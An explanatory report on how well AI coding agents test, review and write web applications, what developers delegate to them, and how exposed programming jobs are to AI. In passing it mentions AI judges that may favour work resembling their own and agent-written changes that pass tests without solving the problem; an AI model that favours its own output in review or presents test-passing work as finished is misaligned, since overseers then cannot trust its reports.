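An owner with no list of tests needs an AI that can work out what to check. The tester in Liang and colleagues' system did well in a trial on small programs with one planted defect each, such as a calculator that subtracted when it should have added. It rejected the broken programs in all 20 checks and wrongly rejected working ones in five of 20. But the trial doesn't show whether it can work out what to check, because it was told what to try each time.

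Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed that help in *WebTestBench*. They built 100 web applications with Lovable, and people wrote a checklist for each and recorded which items failed. An AI agent then received only the original request and the application. It had to write its own checklist, try each item in a browser and report the defects.

The best of the ten models, GPT-5.1, found a third of the recorded defects on average, and only about a quarter of its reports were correct. Some false alarms came from pages that were just slow to update. The agents also tended to pass an item when they saw no clear evidence of a fault.

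Much of the trouble began with the models' checklists, which covered about 80% of the functions that people had listed but only about half of the constraints, such as a rule that two people can't reserve the same meeting room for overlapping times. The clinic's double-booking fault is this kind of omission. When Kong and colleagues supplied the human checklist, GPT-5.1 found 63% of the defects, nearly twice as many as without it.

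These models are about a year old, and current ones would presumably do better. Still, *Framework and Benchmark for Code-Driven Agentic Testing in Web Development* (Hong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reported in September that every model tested did poorly at finding subtle defects in 102 AI-built applications.

### Looking for missing permission checks

Permission flaws are harder still to catch, because the application appears to work. In *ABSENTIA*, Duarte, Oke and colleagues (2026) collected 30 published access-control flaws from 25 open-source web applications. Half of the flaws were missing ownership checks like the clinic's. Two widely used code scanners, CodeQL and Semgrep, found none of the 30, though Semgrep produced 6,398 reports on the same code. Scanners can recognise a dangerous database command in any program, but they have no rule for who owns a record such as an invoice.

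A general AI agent did only slightly better. Running on MiniMax-2.5, a model anyone can download, it found three of the 30 flaws when told to audit each project. It used an average of 59 of its 200 available turns, and in 24 of the 30 runs it stopped because it judged the job finished.

ABSENTIA, the researchers' system, uses the same model but sets in advance what the model must read. It first lists every route in the application. For each route, an agent reads the code and writes down what the route should guarantee, for example that only the account that owns an invoice can see it. The agent then looks for the code that enforces the guarantee and tries to describe a request that would break it. If it can, it reports the route.

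This procedure found 19 of the 30 flaws, but it also flagged the repaired versions of two of them, so 17 is the safer count. Nearly all of the improvement came from having the agent check the routes one at a time instead of letting it decide when to stop. That fairly simple change alone raised the number from three to 18. Asking for a specific request that breaks the rule added one more and cut the number of reports per application from 119 to 77.

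A person still has to check ABSENTIA's reports. A stronger model judged about half of them correct, and a human expert confirmed 42% in a smaller sample. ABSENTIA costs a median of $44 per application, but reading 77 reports would cost $3,850 at half an hour each and $100 an hour, the time and rate Haynes assumed for reviewing one AI-written solution. The clinic's application would have far fewer routes than these projects, whose median was 220, so the bill would be smaller, but its owner couldn't judge the reports herself.

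The system also has to infer each access rule from the code. Duarte and colleagues tested it mostly on large, established projects, where the data model and neighbouring code give good clues about who should see what. A vibe-coded application may contain fewer of these clues.

### Second opinions from other models

Another option is to use several models. Wu and colleagues found that at least one of their six models produced working, secure code on 198 of 450 tasks (44.0%). The best single model, Claude Fable 5, did so on 113 (25.1%). All six succeeded on only 19 tasks, and exactly one succeeded on 62. The researchers conclude that having a second model review the first, or having several work together, would cover more tasks than any single agent.

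That is plausible, but the 44% doesn't measure it, because hidden security tests picked out the successful attempt each time. An owner with six versions of her booking site wouldn't have those tests.

Six attempts also have more chances to succeed than one, even if the same model makes them all. In the replay experiment, three identical runs disagreed in 22% of cases. Since each model tried each benchmark task only once, nobody can tell how much of the gain came from using different models and how much from trying again. With one sentence about security added to its prompt, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 46.2% in a single attempt per task, slightly above the pooled result for six models without that sentence. For most owners, adding the sentence would be better value than running six models.

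No model secured the remaining 252 tasks (56%) in the original runs. AI reviewers that miss the same flaws won't correct each other, and flaws that depend on unstated policies seem to be a shared weakness, since all six models scored lowest on them.

Records of real projects don't yet show whether an independent AI reviews code better than the model that wrote it. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) examined AI reviews of AI-written changes, but public records name the product and rarely the model inside it, so two differently named tools may run the same model. The study proposes a controlled comparison with planted flaws, partly because AI judges may favour work that resembles their own.

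### Whether a reviewer can do without the policy

The case for dropping human review rests on how much these tools improve with simple changes. Adding one sentence to the prompt nearly doubled GPT-5.6 Sol's joint pass rate, and following a procedure raised the number of access-control flaws one model found from three to 19. Agents are also good at repairs. *Repairing Broken Access Control in Web Applications with LLMs* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) gave AI systems descriptions of 46 real access-control flaws, and Claude Code with Opus 4.8 repaired 79% of them without breaking the functions that the tests covered. One AI-written repair in the study also closed a separate hole that had gone unnoticed for over three years. The clinic's owner has no expert to review her software, so an AI that catches half the flaws would be a large improvement for her.

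A reviewer, human or AI, can't call a permission wrong without knowing what it should be. The repair experiment supplied that information, because a description of a flaw includes which request the application should have refused. According to the paper on the experiment, the intended policy is rarely documented, and the source code is often its only real specification. In a vibe-coded application, an AI agent wrote that code from a short request, so a reviewer who takes the policy from the code is checking the agent's guess about the policy against itself.

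This reply is weak for rules that every application shares, such as scrambling passwords, and for safe assumptions, such as keeping patients out of each other's records, but strong for rules that only the clinic can decide. More capable models will guess those rules better, but two clinics can reasonably want different ones.

The owner doesn't need to read code to know the policy, though. They could write down who may see and change each kind of record, and an agent could create a test account for each role and try every request from every account. Duarte and colleagues describe existing tools that replay one user's requests from another user's session. These tools need a running copy of the application and an account for every role, and agents could do much of that work.

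A written policy wouldn't guarantee a correct result, since the agents in Tenzai's tests broke complicated access rules even when the prompt stated them. None of these experiments gave an AI reviewer an owner's written access policy and counted the violations it found. The closest evidence comes from Kong and colleagues. The best model they tested caught nearly twice as many defects when it had a human-written checklist, but it still missed more than a third.

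## What developers hand over and what they keep

Professional developers can read an agent's code and usually have colleagues who review it. The clinic's owner has neither advantage, so the work professionals give to agents and the work they keep are useful evidence of where agents can be trusted. The evidence is indirect, because people also keep work out of habit or enjoyment.

### Usage records

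Anthropic (2025) sorted 500,000 coding conversations from 6 to 13 April 2025, half from its chatbot and half from Claude Code. JavaScript and TypeScript, the main programming languages of web pages, made up 31% of the queries. HTML and CSS, which set a page's content and appearance, made up another 28%, and Python 14%. The most common jobs included interface components (12%) and web and mobile applications (8%). Developers were mostly handing over work whose results they could look at. The data cover only what people asked for, not whether they kept the code.

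Claude did the task itself in 79% of the Claude Code conversations, compared with 49% of the chatbot conversations. In 36% of the Claude Code conversations, Claude still worked in a loop with a person who checked results or passed back error messages.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) is the newest comparable study, covering about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. An AI classifier labelled each session by its main purpose. Over the seven months, the share of sessions mainly spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%. Running and deploying software rose from 14% to 21%, and data analysis and writing together doubled to about 20%. Agents may have been leaving fewer bugs to fix, but the share spent on fixing would also have fallen if people had found more uses for the tool.

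The classifier also listed the decisions in each session. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished, and about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. At the clinic, the owner would decide to let patients cancel online, and the agent would decide how to build that feature.

The 70% figure may overstate how much people decide, because a classifier can most easily find decisions that somebody discussed. When an agent settles an unstated policy just by writing the code, the transcript may not show that there was a decision to make. The sample also leaves out sessions that ran without a person, which Anthropic describes as a substantial share of use.

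In a separate report from June, Anthropic (2026) rated how much users left to Claude's judgement, on a scale from one to five. Translations and calculations scored lowest, because the request largely determines the answer. Websites and applications scored among the highest, because a short request for either leaves most of the choices open. Building an application is also one of the most popular requests.

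### Who lets agents write the code

JetBrains, a company that sells programming tools, surveyed more than 15,000 professional developers between May and July 2026. According to its *AI Coding Agents* (2026), 90% use agents at work at least weekly and 68% use them daily. But the average developer says agents write only about 47% of their code without help, according to JetBrains' *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026). Another 38% is written with some AI assistance and 27% entirely by hand. These figures total more than 100% because people answered in bands. About 22% of developers get more than four fifths of their code from agents.

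About a quarter of senior developers have agents write more than 80% of their code, a larger share than among juniors, who more often write code themselves with AI assistance. The most likely explanation is that seniors can tell more quickly whether an agent's work is good, though they may also have more freedom to choose how they work.

Anthropic's session records fit that explanation. Its classifier rated each user's expertise in the task. Novices' sessions ended in verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or higher. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without any code 19% of the time, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. These figures compare similar kinds of work, so the whole gap is unlikely to come from experts choosing easier tasks.

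A person's profession mattered much less. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for everyone else. The expertise rating measured knowledge of the particular problem, so an accountant who knows which rules a script must enforce counts as an expert even without knowing how to program. The clinic's owner would count as an expert on bookings and a novice on access control. Verified success requires only a sign such as passing tests, saved code or a satisfied user, so her application could pass its tests, be saved and satisfy her while still letting Ben read Ana's appointment.

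Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them. They reported using Claude in 59% of their work on average, but more than half said they could "fully delegate" only 0–20% of their work. The form, Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, offered answers in 20-point bands starting at 0–20%, so some of these people may not fully delegate anything. Respondents also differed on whether full delegation meant no checking or only a light check.

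That survey is now old. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026 Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company was merging into its main codebase. Engineers still directed the work and reviewed the results.

### Developers' estimates and the clock

METR (2026), a nonprofit research group that measures what AI systems can do, has run two experiments that timed experienced open-source developers. In the first, from February to June 2025, 16 developers listed 246 tasks from their own projects, most of them an hour or two long, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. METR then randomly allowed or disallowed AI for each task, so any consistent difference in time came from the AI.

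In one study, developers working on large codebases they knew very well took 19% longer to finish tasks with AI. They thought it had saved them time, and their estimates were off by about 40 percentage points on average. In codebases like these, an agent lacks much of what the developer knows, and the developer has little to learn from it.

The second experiment began in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, and covered more than 800 tasks. The next table shows both experiments alongside a survey METR ran in early 2026.

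| Source | Change in time with AI | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, 16 developers | 19% more | 2% more to 39% more |
| Second experiment, 10 returning developers | 18% less | 38% less to 9% more |
| Second experiment, 47 new developers | 4% less | 15% less to 9% more |
| Survey, 349 technical workers | 67% less ("three times as fast") | their own estimates |

Both ranges in the second experiment include zero effect. METR considers the results unreliable and thinks the real saving was probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, though a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour will also have put people off. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to risk doing without AI. One said they avoided any task that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 without it.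 The tasks where AI helps most were therefore the most likely to be missing. The recorded times were unreliable too, because people who run several agents often do something else while they wait.

Developers have some idea of where AI helps. TFD (2026) reanalysed the same data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* and estimated a speedup of 6% overall and 12% on tasks that developers had predicted, before random assignment, would be much quicker with AI. The developers still overestimated the speedup on those tasks.

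In METR's 2026 survey, the median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how the question was worded. Both can be true if AI makes it quick to do minor jobs that people would otherwise skip. For example, a researcher might have an agent build an interactive chart that nobody would have spent days making by hand. In Anthropic's 2025 survey, employees estimated that 27% of the work they did with Claude would not otherwise have been done.

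Even the lower figures may be too high. Of the seven people who reported a tenfold gain or more on at least two questions, only two had public work that METR could examine, and METR was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff, who know about the 40-point error, gave the lowest estimates of any group. Anthropic's employees gave a median estimate of four times as much output in March 2026, and the company expects the true figure to be somewhat lower.

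These results don't show that AI still slows developers down, because the first experiment used tools that are now nearly two years old and agents have improved a lot since the second. Nobody has timed current agents in a way that avoids the selection problem, so it is unknown how much time they save, and developers' own impressions are weak evidence of the amount.

### Code that passes its tests and still gets refused

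METR (2026) paid four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, to review 296 AI-written changes to three open-source projects. The changes were attempts at tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems graded by automated tests. The reviewers weren't told who or what had written each change.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years before. They accepted only 68% of these, which suggests how much such decisions depend on the reviewer. METR therefore scored the AI models relative to that figure, so a model scored 50% if maintainers accepted 34% of its changes.

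On that scale, the maintainers' acceptance rate was about 24 points below the rate at which the same models passed the tests. Maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the changes that passed. The 68% is uncertain because it is based on 47 changes, and the true rate could be anywhere from about 54% to 80%. METR did not include that uncertainty in its margins, but the gap is large enough to remain when it is included.

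Reviewers gave three main reasons for refusing:

- The code was poor, for example because it was too long or ignored the project's conventions.
- The change broke something elsewhere in the project.
- The change did not solve the problem, although it had passed the tests.

The first largely concerns standards that tests don't measure. The other two are mistakes that better tests would have caught. The tests rarely rejected code that maintainers would have accepted. Among 27 problems where an AI's change had failed the tests, maintainers would have accepted such a change for only one. A failed test was therefore a much stronger reason to reject the code than a passed test was to accept it.

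The AI had no chance to revise its code after comments, as a human developer normally would, but it benefited from reviewers ignoring missing tests. Current models far outperform the newest of the five tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5, on *Vibe Code Bench*, so the gap could well be smaller today. Many Anthropic employees believe that Claude's code was worse than their colleagues' in late 2025 and about equal to it by mid-2026, although they are judging their own company's product.

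### What happens to agents' changes in real projects

Maintainers' decisions on GitHub offer far more cases, but they can reject a pull request for many reasons. Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, started from 9,799 pull requests that agents had opened in popular projects and people had commented on. Projects merged 63% of them. The researchers read 717 of the pull requests in detail, and two people classified each one.

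Of 353 rejected pull requests that researchers read, 35.7% had a clear technical fault, such as a failing test. Another 31.2% were closed for workflow reasons, such as someone having already made the same change, and 33.1% were rejected for no visible reason. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) sorted 600 rejections into different categories and found a similar pattern. In 38%, no reviewer had engaged meaningfully with the request. Another 22% were rejected for code faults and 31% for problems with the request itself, such as duplicating other work or adding a feature the maintainers didn't want.

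A maintainer may reject a feature that works perfectly because it doesn't fit their view of what the project is for. Rejection rates therefore can't be treated as failure rates, even when comparing agents. In *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (2026), projects accepted 85.8% of pull requests from OpenAI's Codex and 55.5% of those from Devin, but in the sample Peralta and colleagues read, workflow reasons accounted for 45% of Devin's rejections and 17% of Codex's.

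Comparing merge rates is fairer when the developers and projects are the same. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites research that made this comparison and found that projects merged Claude Code's pull requests less often than human-written ones from the same developers. It also cites several findings that larger changes are less likely to be merged.

Acceptance is also hard to interpret. Peralta and colleagues read 364 merged requests and found that 79% had been merged without visible feedback or correction from a reviewer. For Codex, it was 165 out of 167. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) looked at agents' attempts to make software run faster and found that half of the accepted requests closed within 1.2 hours and a quarter within about six minutes. Six minutes is very little time to measure whether a program has become faster. Some authors may have checked the change before opening the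 request, but the public record wouldn't include that.

### Review under load

More code means more to review. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) reports a 2025 comparison of teams by Faros AI, which sells software for measuring engineering teams, based on telemetry from over 10,000 developers. Teams that used AI heavily completed 21% more tasks and merged 98% more pull requests, but review time rose 91%, the average request grew by 154%, and bug counts rose 9%. The teams weren't assigned AI at random, so other differences between them could explain part of this. Still, merged requests increased much more than completed tasks, which suggests that counts of merged code exaggerate how much teams get done.

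In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), developers attributed the pressure on reviewers to the number, size and quality of requests, demands to be productive, and authors who are careless about what they submit. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) found that 60.7% of reviewers consider low-effort AI submissions from newcomers a problem, and 25.9% consider them a major one.

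Reviewers divide their time differently when an AI wrote the code. In *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), 239 reviewers ranked eight review activities by time spent, with 1 for the most. For requests that were candidates for merging, running the code themselves had an average rank of 5.98 when a person wrote it and 4.91 when an AI did. Writing feedback moved down by 0.81. This makes sense if AI-written code tends to look plausible, because reviewers would then learn less from reading it than from running it. The ranks are relative, so they don't show whether reviewers spend more time in total.

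Public records suggest that many developers put less effort into review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) followed open-source AI projects from early 2024 to mid-2026, with at least 54,000 merged requests in every quarter. Comments per request fell to 36% of the early-2024 level where there were traces of AI use and to 46% where there were none. Some of the fall may be because developers now run code instead of commenting on it, which leaves no trace. That makes it harder to explain why fewer than 30% of requests from people who run fleets of agents got a review, compared with about 80% of requests without signs of AI.

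Comments also fell on requests without traces of AI, so reviewers seem to be commenting less on everyone's code, either because they have too much to review or because some of those requests contain undeclared AI code. In both cases, the drop in comments is not evidence that reviewers trust agents more.

### Why people keep what they keep

Of the three human jobs, developers most clearly keep deciding what the software should do. Anthropic's engineers told the company that they kept high-level design and choices that depend on taste or knowledge of the organisation, partly because the AI would fail for lack of information. One engineer knew a lot about the team's code that Claude would not know at the start, and found it quicker to do the job than to write it all down. Without a better written description, a better model would have the same difficulty.

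This boundary has moved, however. At Anthropic, design and planning rose from 1% to 10% of Claude Code use between February and August 2025. More recently, Anthropic took 129 moments at which a researcher had gone down an unproductive path and asked its models what they would have done next. In 64% of cases, another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, preferred Claude Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice. The test shows that some decisions people now make could go to an AI, but not that the model has better judgement overall, because it used only moments where the human had chosen badly. The clinic still has to decide its own rules, such as whether to refund a late cancellation.

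The engineers handed over self-contained tasks whose results they could check at a glance, throwaway code, and simple work in areas they didn't know well. They watched high-stakes work closely. A security engineer described one of Claude's proposals as "really smart in the dangerous way", something only an experienced person would have recognised as a problem. Fear of AI failure is hard to separate from accountability here, because people check most carefully when they would have to explain a failure.

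Developers raise accountability most directly when they complain about other people's work. In the survey on who bears the burden of review, the few reviewers who added comments objected to submissions that nobody seemed to stand behind or that only repeated a tool's output. Some developers and companies see human review as the obstacle to AI's promised gains, while others insist that a person must remain answerable at every step. Better models would reduce the need to review code for errors, but they would not by themselves settle who is responsible for the errors that remain.

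Habit and taste explain some of the rest. Engineers kept tasks they enjoyed, and one rarely used Claude for anything that would take under ten minutes. In JetBrains' survey, 32% to 35% of developers in China, Japan and South Korea had agents write more than 80% of their code, about twice the share in Europe. Agents are unlikely to work twice as well in East Asia, so custom and company rules probably account for much of the difference. Habit now also makes some developers reluctant to work without AI, as METR found when it tried to pay people to do so.

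Developers who hand over the writing of code to AI may eventually find it harder to check that code. Several of Anthropic's engineers worried that using Claude was eroding the skills they needed to supervise it. One senior engineer mostly used AI for tasks where they already knew what the right answer looked like. They had learned to recognise it by writing code the hard way, and thought that someone starting now would have to make a deliberate effort to learn this.

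## Measuring how far programming jobs are exposed

Developers hand over work to AI one task at a time, and economists who study the effect on jobs usually begin with task exposure, the share of a job's tasks that AI can speed up or take over. This figure depends heavily on how the tasks were scored, and a high one doesn't necessarily mean that jobs will be lost.

### Could a model halve the time?

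Much of the research uses exposure scores from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023). The paper covers 19,265 tasks from O\*NET, a US government database of what people do in about 1,000 occupations. People and an early version of GPT-4 judged whether a language model could at least halve the time each task takes, with no loss of quality. A task scores 1 if the model alone could do this, 0.5 if the model would need extra software built around it, and 0 otherwise. An occupation's exposure is the average score of its tasks, with core tasks counting double.

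The average occupation's exposure depends heavily on the 0.5 given to tasks that need extra software. Using the human ratings, it is 30% with that score, 14% if those tasks score 0, and 46% if they score 1. That software was mostly hypothetical in 2023, but a coding agent's harness is software of this kind, so some programming tasks that scored 0.5 should probably score 1 today.

Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in their method. Their raters knew language models well but mostly didn't do the jobs they were rating, and people and GPT-4 agreed on only about two thirds of the scores. Their exposure scores also don't distinguish between tools that help workers and tools that replace them.

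The quality condition is a particular problem for software because it counts quality as equal if the person receiving the work wouldn't notice or care that a model had helped. The clinic's owner wouldn't notice a missing ownership check, so writing access rules could score as fully exposed even if the model's version let Ben read Ana's appointment.

### What people actually use Claude for

In March 2026, Anthropic published a measure called observed exposure, which counts a task only if people are already using Claude for it at work. Its scores can differ greatly from those on the older scale. Authorizing drug refills, for example, scores 1 on that scale, but Anthropic had not seen Claude doing it.

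The calculation starts from the tasks that Eloundou and colleagues rated as feasible. A task counts as covered if it appears often enough in work-related use of Claude. A covered task gets full weight if Claude does it alone and half weight if Claude assists a person. Anthropic then averages the tasks in each occupation, weighting each by its share of working time.

Suppose a developer who builds sites like the clinic's divides her week as follows. The numbers are invented.

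| Task | Share of her week | Use of AI | Weight | Contribution to exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interface code | 30% | Automated | 1 | 30% |
| CRUD | 20% | Automated | 1 | 20% |
| Debugging | 20% | Assisted | 0.5 | 10% |
| Access rules | 15% | None | 0 | 0% |
| Talking to clients | 15% | None | 0 | 0% |
| **Total** | **100%** | | | **60%** |

Her observed exposure is 60%, but that doesn't mean AI saves her 60% of her time or that her employer needs 60% fewer developers. Suppose she used to finish one application in a 40-hour week. An agent now writes the interface and the CRUD code, while she spends two hours instructing it and checking its work. It also halves her debugging time.

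| Task | Hours per application before | Hours per application with an agent | Share of her week with an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interface code and CRUD | 20 | 2 | 11% |
| Debugging | 8 | 4 | 22% |
| Access rules | 6 | 6 | 33% |
| Talking to clients | 6 | 6 | 33% |
| **Total** | **40** | **18** | |

She can now finish about 2.2 applications a week, and she spends two thirds of her time on the two tasks that AI doesn't help with. Recalculating her exposure with the new hours gives 22% (11% plus half of 22%), even though the agent is doing the same work. This kind of score therefore depends on whether the time shares come from before or after people adopted the tool.

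The score also cannot record that AI has made a task longer. The developer used to write the access rules along with everything else, so she knew where each one was. Now she has to find the places in the agent's code that need a check, and agents often leave these checks out. If this doubles the time for access rules to 12 hours per application, each application takes 24 hours and access rules fill half her week, but they still contribute 0% to her exposure. She still builds more applications than before, about 1.7 a week, but the extra time on access rules has removed a good part of the gain.

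### Figures for programmers and web developers

Computer programmers have the highest observed exposure of any occupation, at 75%, followed by data entry keyers at 67%. Thirty percent of US workers are in jobs with no measurable exposure. Computing and mathematical occupations as a group have an observed exposure of 33%, compared with 94% on the older theoretical measure.

"Computer programmer" is a narrower category than it sounds. *AI and Coder Employment* (Crane and Soto, 2026), a study by two Federal Reserve economists, puts the occupation at about 0.3% of US employment, compared with 1.4% for software developers. Roughly, programmers write code to someone else's design, while developers also decide what to build, so the 75% figure shouldn't be applied to everyone who programs.

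Crane and Soto point out that O\*NET's task list for software developers mostly covers things like designing software and meeting clients, which makes it look as if they do little coding. In practice most of them write a lot of code, so an index that relies on the list could easily understate how exposed they are.

Web developers, whose work is closest to the work on the clinic's site, are even harder to isolate in the data. The employment survey that Crane and Soto use groups them with computer scientists, and neither of Anthropic's 2026 exposure reports gives a separate figure for them.

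The 33% probably understates how much AI does in computing jobs. It covers only Claude, not other companies' models, and the data predate much of this year's progress in coding agents. Anthropic's June 2026 survey of about 9,700 Claude users supports this, though it gives no new figure for programmers. Across occupations, people said AI could do a larger share of their work than observed exposure suggested, but a smaller share than the theoretical measure did. Nearly six in ten expected the share to be higher in a year, and more than a third thought AI would then be able to do most or nearly all of their tasks. These are regular Claude users, about 30% of them in computing and mathematical jobs, so their answers don't represent workers in general.

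Crane and Soto found that the scores from Eloundou and colleagues and an earlier Anthropic index disagreed about half the time on which jobs belonged in the most exposed fifth of employment, but both put more than 98% of coders in that group. So programming is clearly among the most exposed kinds of work, and employment statistics should show an effect on programming jobs before they show one in most other occupations.

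### Fewer young workers in exposed jobs

The best-known evidence comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for a large share of American employers. Using its records up to September 2025, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) estimated in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 16% relative to the least exposed, after allowing for changes that affected a whole firm at once.

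Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) updated the paper in August with data up to June 2026 and a simpler headline measure. Since November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, employment of this age group had fallen about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grown about 10% in the other three. If the exposed jobs had kept pace, employment in them would be at 110% of its old level, but it is at 89%:

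0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81

That is a shortfall of 19%, up from 15% a year earlier on the same measure. The 16% and 19% figures come from different methods, so the difference between them does not show the trend. The older method has also become less dependable. After the researchers improved their data, the estimates that allow for firm-wide changes still pointed the same way but depended more on technical choices.

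Older workers in the exposed occupations show no comparable gap, and total employment in the most exposed fifth grew by about 4%. Firms seem to have hired fewer young people, and there is no sign that they dismissed more. Young workers' employment fell mainly in occupations where people use Claude to do tasks outright, and was flat or rising where people mostly use it as an assistant.

The 19% figure covers the whole exposed group, which includes customer service staff, clerks and many others as well as programmers. Removing the computer occupations leaves the estimate for young workers almost unchanged.

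Crane and Soto measure coding employment directly, using a monthly household survey. They count everyone in occupations where programming is an important skill, about 3.7% of US employment. The number of coders grew by nearly 5% a year before ChatGPT and by about 1% a year afterwards. Some of that slowdown could be because the industries that employ coders were struggling. To allow for this, Crane and Soto calculated how many coders there would have been if each industry had kept the same proportion of them as it grew or shrank. After this adjustment, growth was still about three percentage points a year lower than before. Over three years, this adds up to roughly 9% fewer coding jobs than the earlier pattern would have produced, although there are more coders than in 2022.

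### What else could explain the slowdown

At about the same time, interest rates rose from March 2022, technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic, and remote work may have made firms less willing to train beginners. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested some of these other possible explanations by comparing occupations that were similar in the relevant respect. The next table shows how far employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell behind employment in the least exposed fifth between November 2022 and June 2026.

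| Comparison allows for | Gap in employment growth |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 18 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 18 points |
| Remote work | 15 points |
| Share of college graduates | 9 points |
| All three | 8 points |

Adjusting for sensitivity to interest rates doesn't change the gap, at least when sensitivity is measured from rate changes before 2020. Adjusting for remote work narrows the gap a little, and adjusting for education halves it. With all three adjustments, the remaining 8-point gap could be due to chance.

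The education result is hard to interpret. Pandemic schooling may have left recent graduates less prepared, in which case the adjustment rightly removes an effect unrelated to AI. But graduates also do the kind of work that language models are good at, so the adjustment may remove part of AI's effect too. It is hard to separate these possibilities with the data because graduates make up no more than 35% of workers in any of the least exposed occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat 9 and 18 points as the ends of a range, which seems reasonable.

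The pandemic boom explains part of the fall, but probably not all of it. Exposed occupations gained about 13 points relative to the others up to mid-2020. By late 2022 they had lost that gain and were back at their relative level of 2018 and 2019. They have since fallen about another 17 points.

Timing is a stronger reason to doubt that AI caused the whole effect. The slowdown in coding jobs dates from about the end of 2022, but coding agents that could finish substantial work alone arrived roughly three years later. Some of the decline may have started before ChatGPT. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, reports that researchers in the US and Britain found weaker hiring of young people in exposed jobs "beginning in 2022", and ChatGPT was available only for the last month of that year. Early language models could help programmers with snippets of code, but they are unlikely to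 have replaced many junior developers by 2023. AI is a more plausible cause of the widening gap since 2025.

Employers could also be reacting to what they expect AI to do. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, cite a survey of more than 1,000 executives in which 21% had made large cuts in anticipation of AI, but only 2% had made them because of AI they had put to use. Cutting in anticipation would reduce entry-level jobs even if the agents performed poorly.

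The size of the gap is also uncertain for the US as a whole. ADP's sample, which overrepresents large firms, showed a 13-point gap between the most and least exposed young workers between 2022 and 2024. A national Census Bureau survey showed a 2-point gap, which could be due to chance. The two figures are much closer for professional, information and financial services (23 and 21 points), where many software developers work.

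### Unemployment, vacancies and layoffs

If AI were putting large numbers of people out of work, unemployment should have risen fastest in the most exposed occupations. Anthropic compared the most exposed quarter of workers with the 30% who have no exposure and found no clear difference in the change in their unemployment rates since late 2022. Its method could detect a rise of about one percentage point relative to the unexposed group, so a white-collar recession that doubled the exposed group's unemployment from 3% to 6% would have shown up.

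This doesn't contradict the payroll data. People who leave university and can't find a first job often have no previous occupation in the survey, so they don't count as unemployed programmers. Others stay in a job they already have, take a different one or go back to studying. Anthropic also looked at hiring and found that the rate at which 22- to 25-year-olds started jobs in exposed occupations had dropped by about 14% compared with 2022, though the drop was barely distinguishable from chance.

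More recent figures for graduates are also reassuring. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no significant rise in unemployment among recent graduates from June to August 2026, when that year's graduates were looking for work. They compared the figures with those for earlier summers, older graduates and young people who hadn't been to college. Including people who wanted a job but weren't counted as unemployed raised the rate by nearly two percentage points but didn't change the conclusion.

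Job postings are easy to misread, though they look like a faster indicator. Anthropic prefers unemployment as a measure partly because postings for one role can fall while openings in a related one rise. A company might stop advertising for a "front-end developer" and look for a "product engineer" to do much of the same work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues add that generative AI can lead employers to post more vacancies they have little intention of filling. A rise or fall in postings for programmers is therefore weak evidence unless payroll records show the same change.

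Layoff announcements are even weaker evidence, because a company may prefer blaming AI to admitting financial trouble. In March 2025, New York added a box to its mass-layoff forms for employers to tick if AI was a cause. Narayanan and Kapoor report that none of the more than 160 companies that filed in the first full year ticked it. By late May 2026 one company had, Nespresso, for 46 of the about 25,000 workers laid off in the state. These filings make a wave of AI layoffs unlikely, but they don't rule out the effect seen in the payroll data, because companies fill in the form themselves and it wouldn't capture a decision not to hire.

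### One task that still needs a person

Exposure indices add up a job's tasks as if they were separate, but a developer's tasks all go into the same application. A clinic can't use a site with a beautiful calendar if the access rules don't work. A job that is 60% exposed is therefore not necessarily closer to disappearing than one that is 40% exposed.

Economists call this the O-ring argument. *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* traces it to a 1993 paper by Michael Kremer, who named it after the small seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In an O-ring job, the quality of the result is found by multiplying the qualities of its tasks. Suppose an application has five parts, four of them perfect (1.0) and one, the access rules, nearly useless (0.1). The average quality of the parts is 0.82, but the quality of the whole application is 0.1.

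*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) applies this to jobs in which machines take over some of the tasks. A worker has a fixed amount of time, so she moves the hours she saves to the tasks she still does, and those tasks become more valuable. If all five parts of the application have a quality of 0.9, raising the access rules to 0.99 adds about 0.06 to the quality of the whole. If an agent has already raised the other four parts to 0.99, the same improvement adds nearly 0.09, so the developer's skill with access rules is worth almost 50% more.

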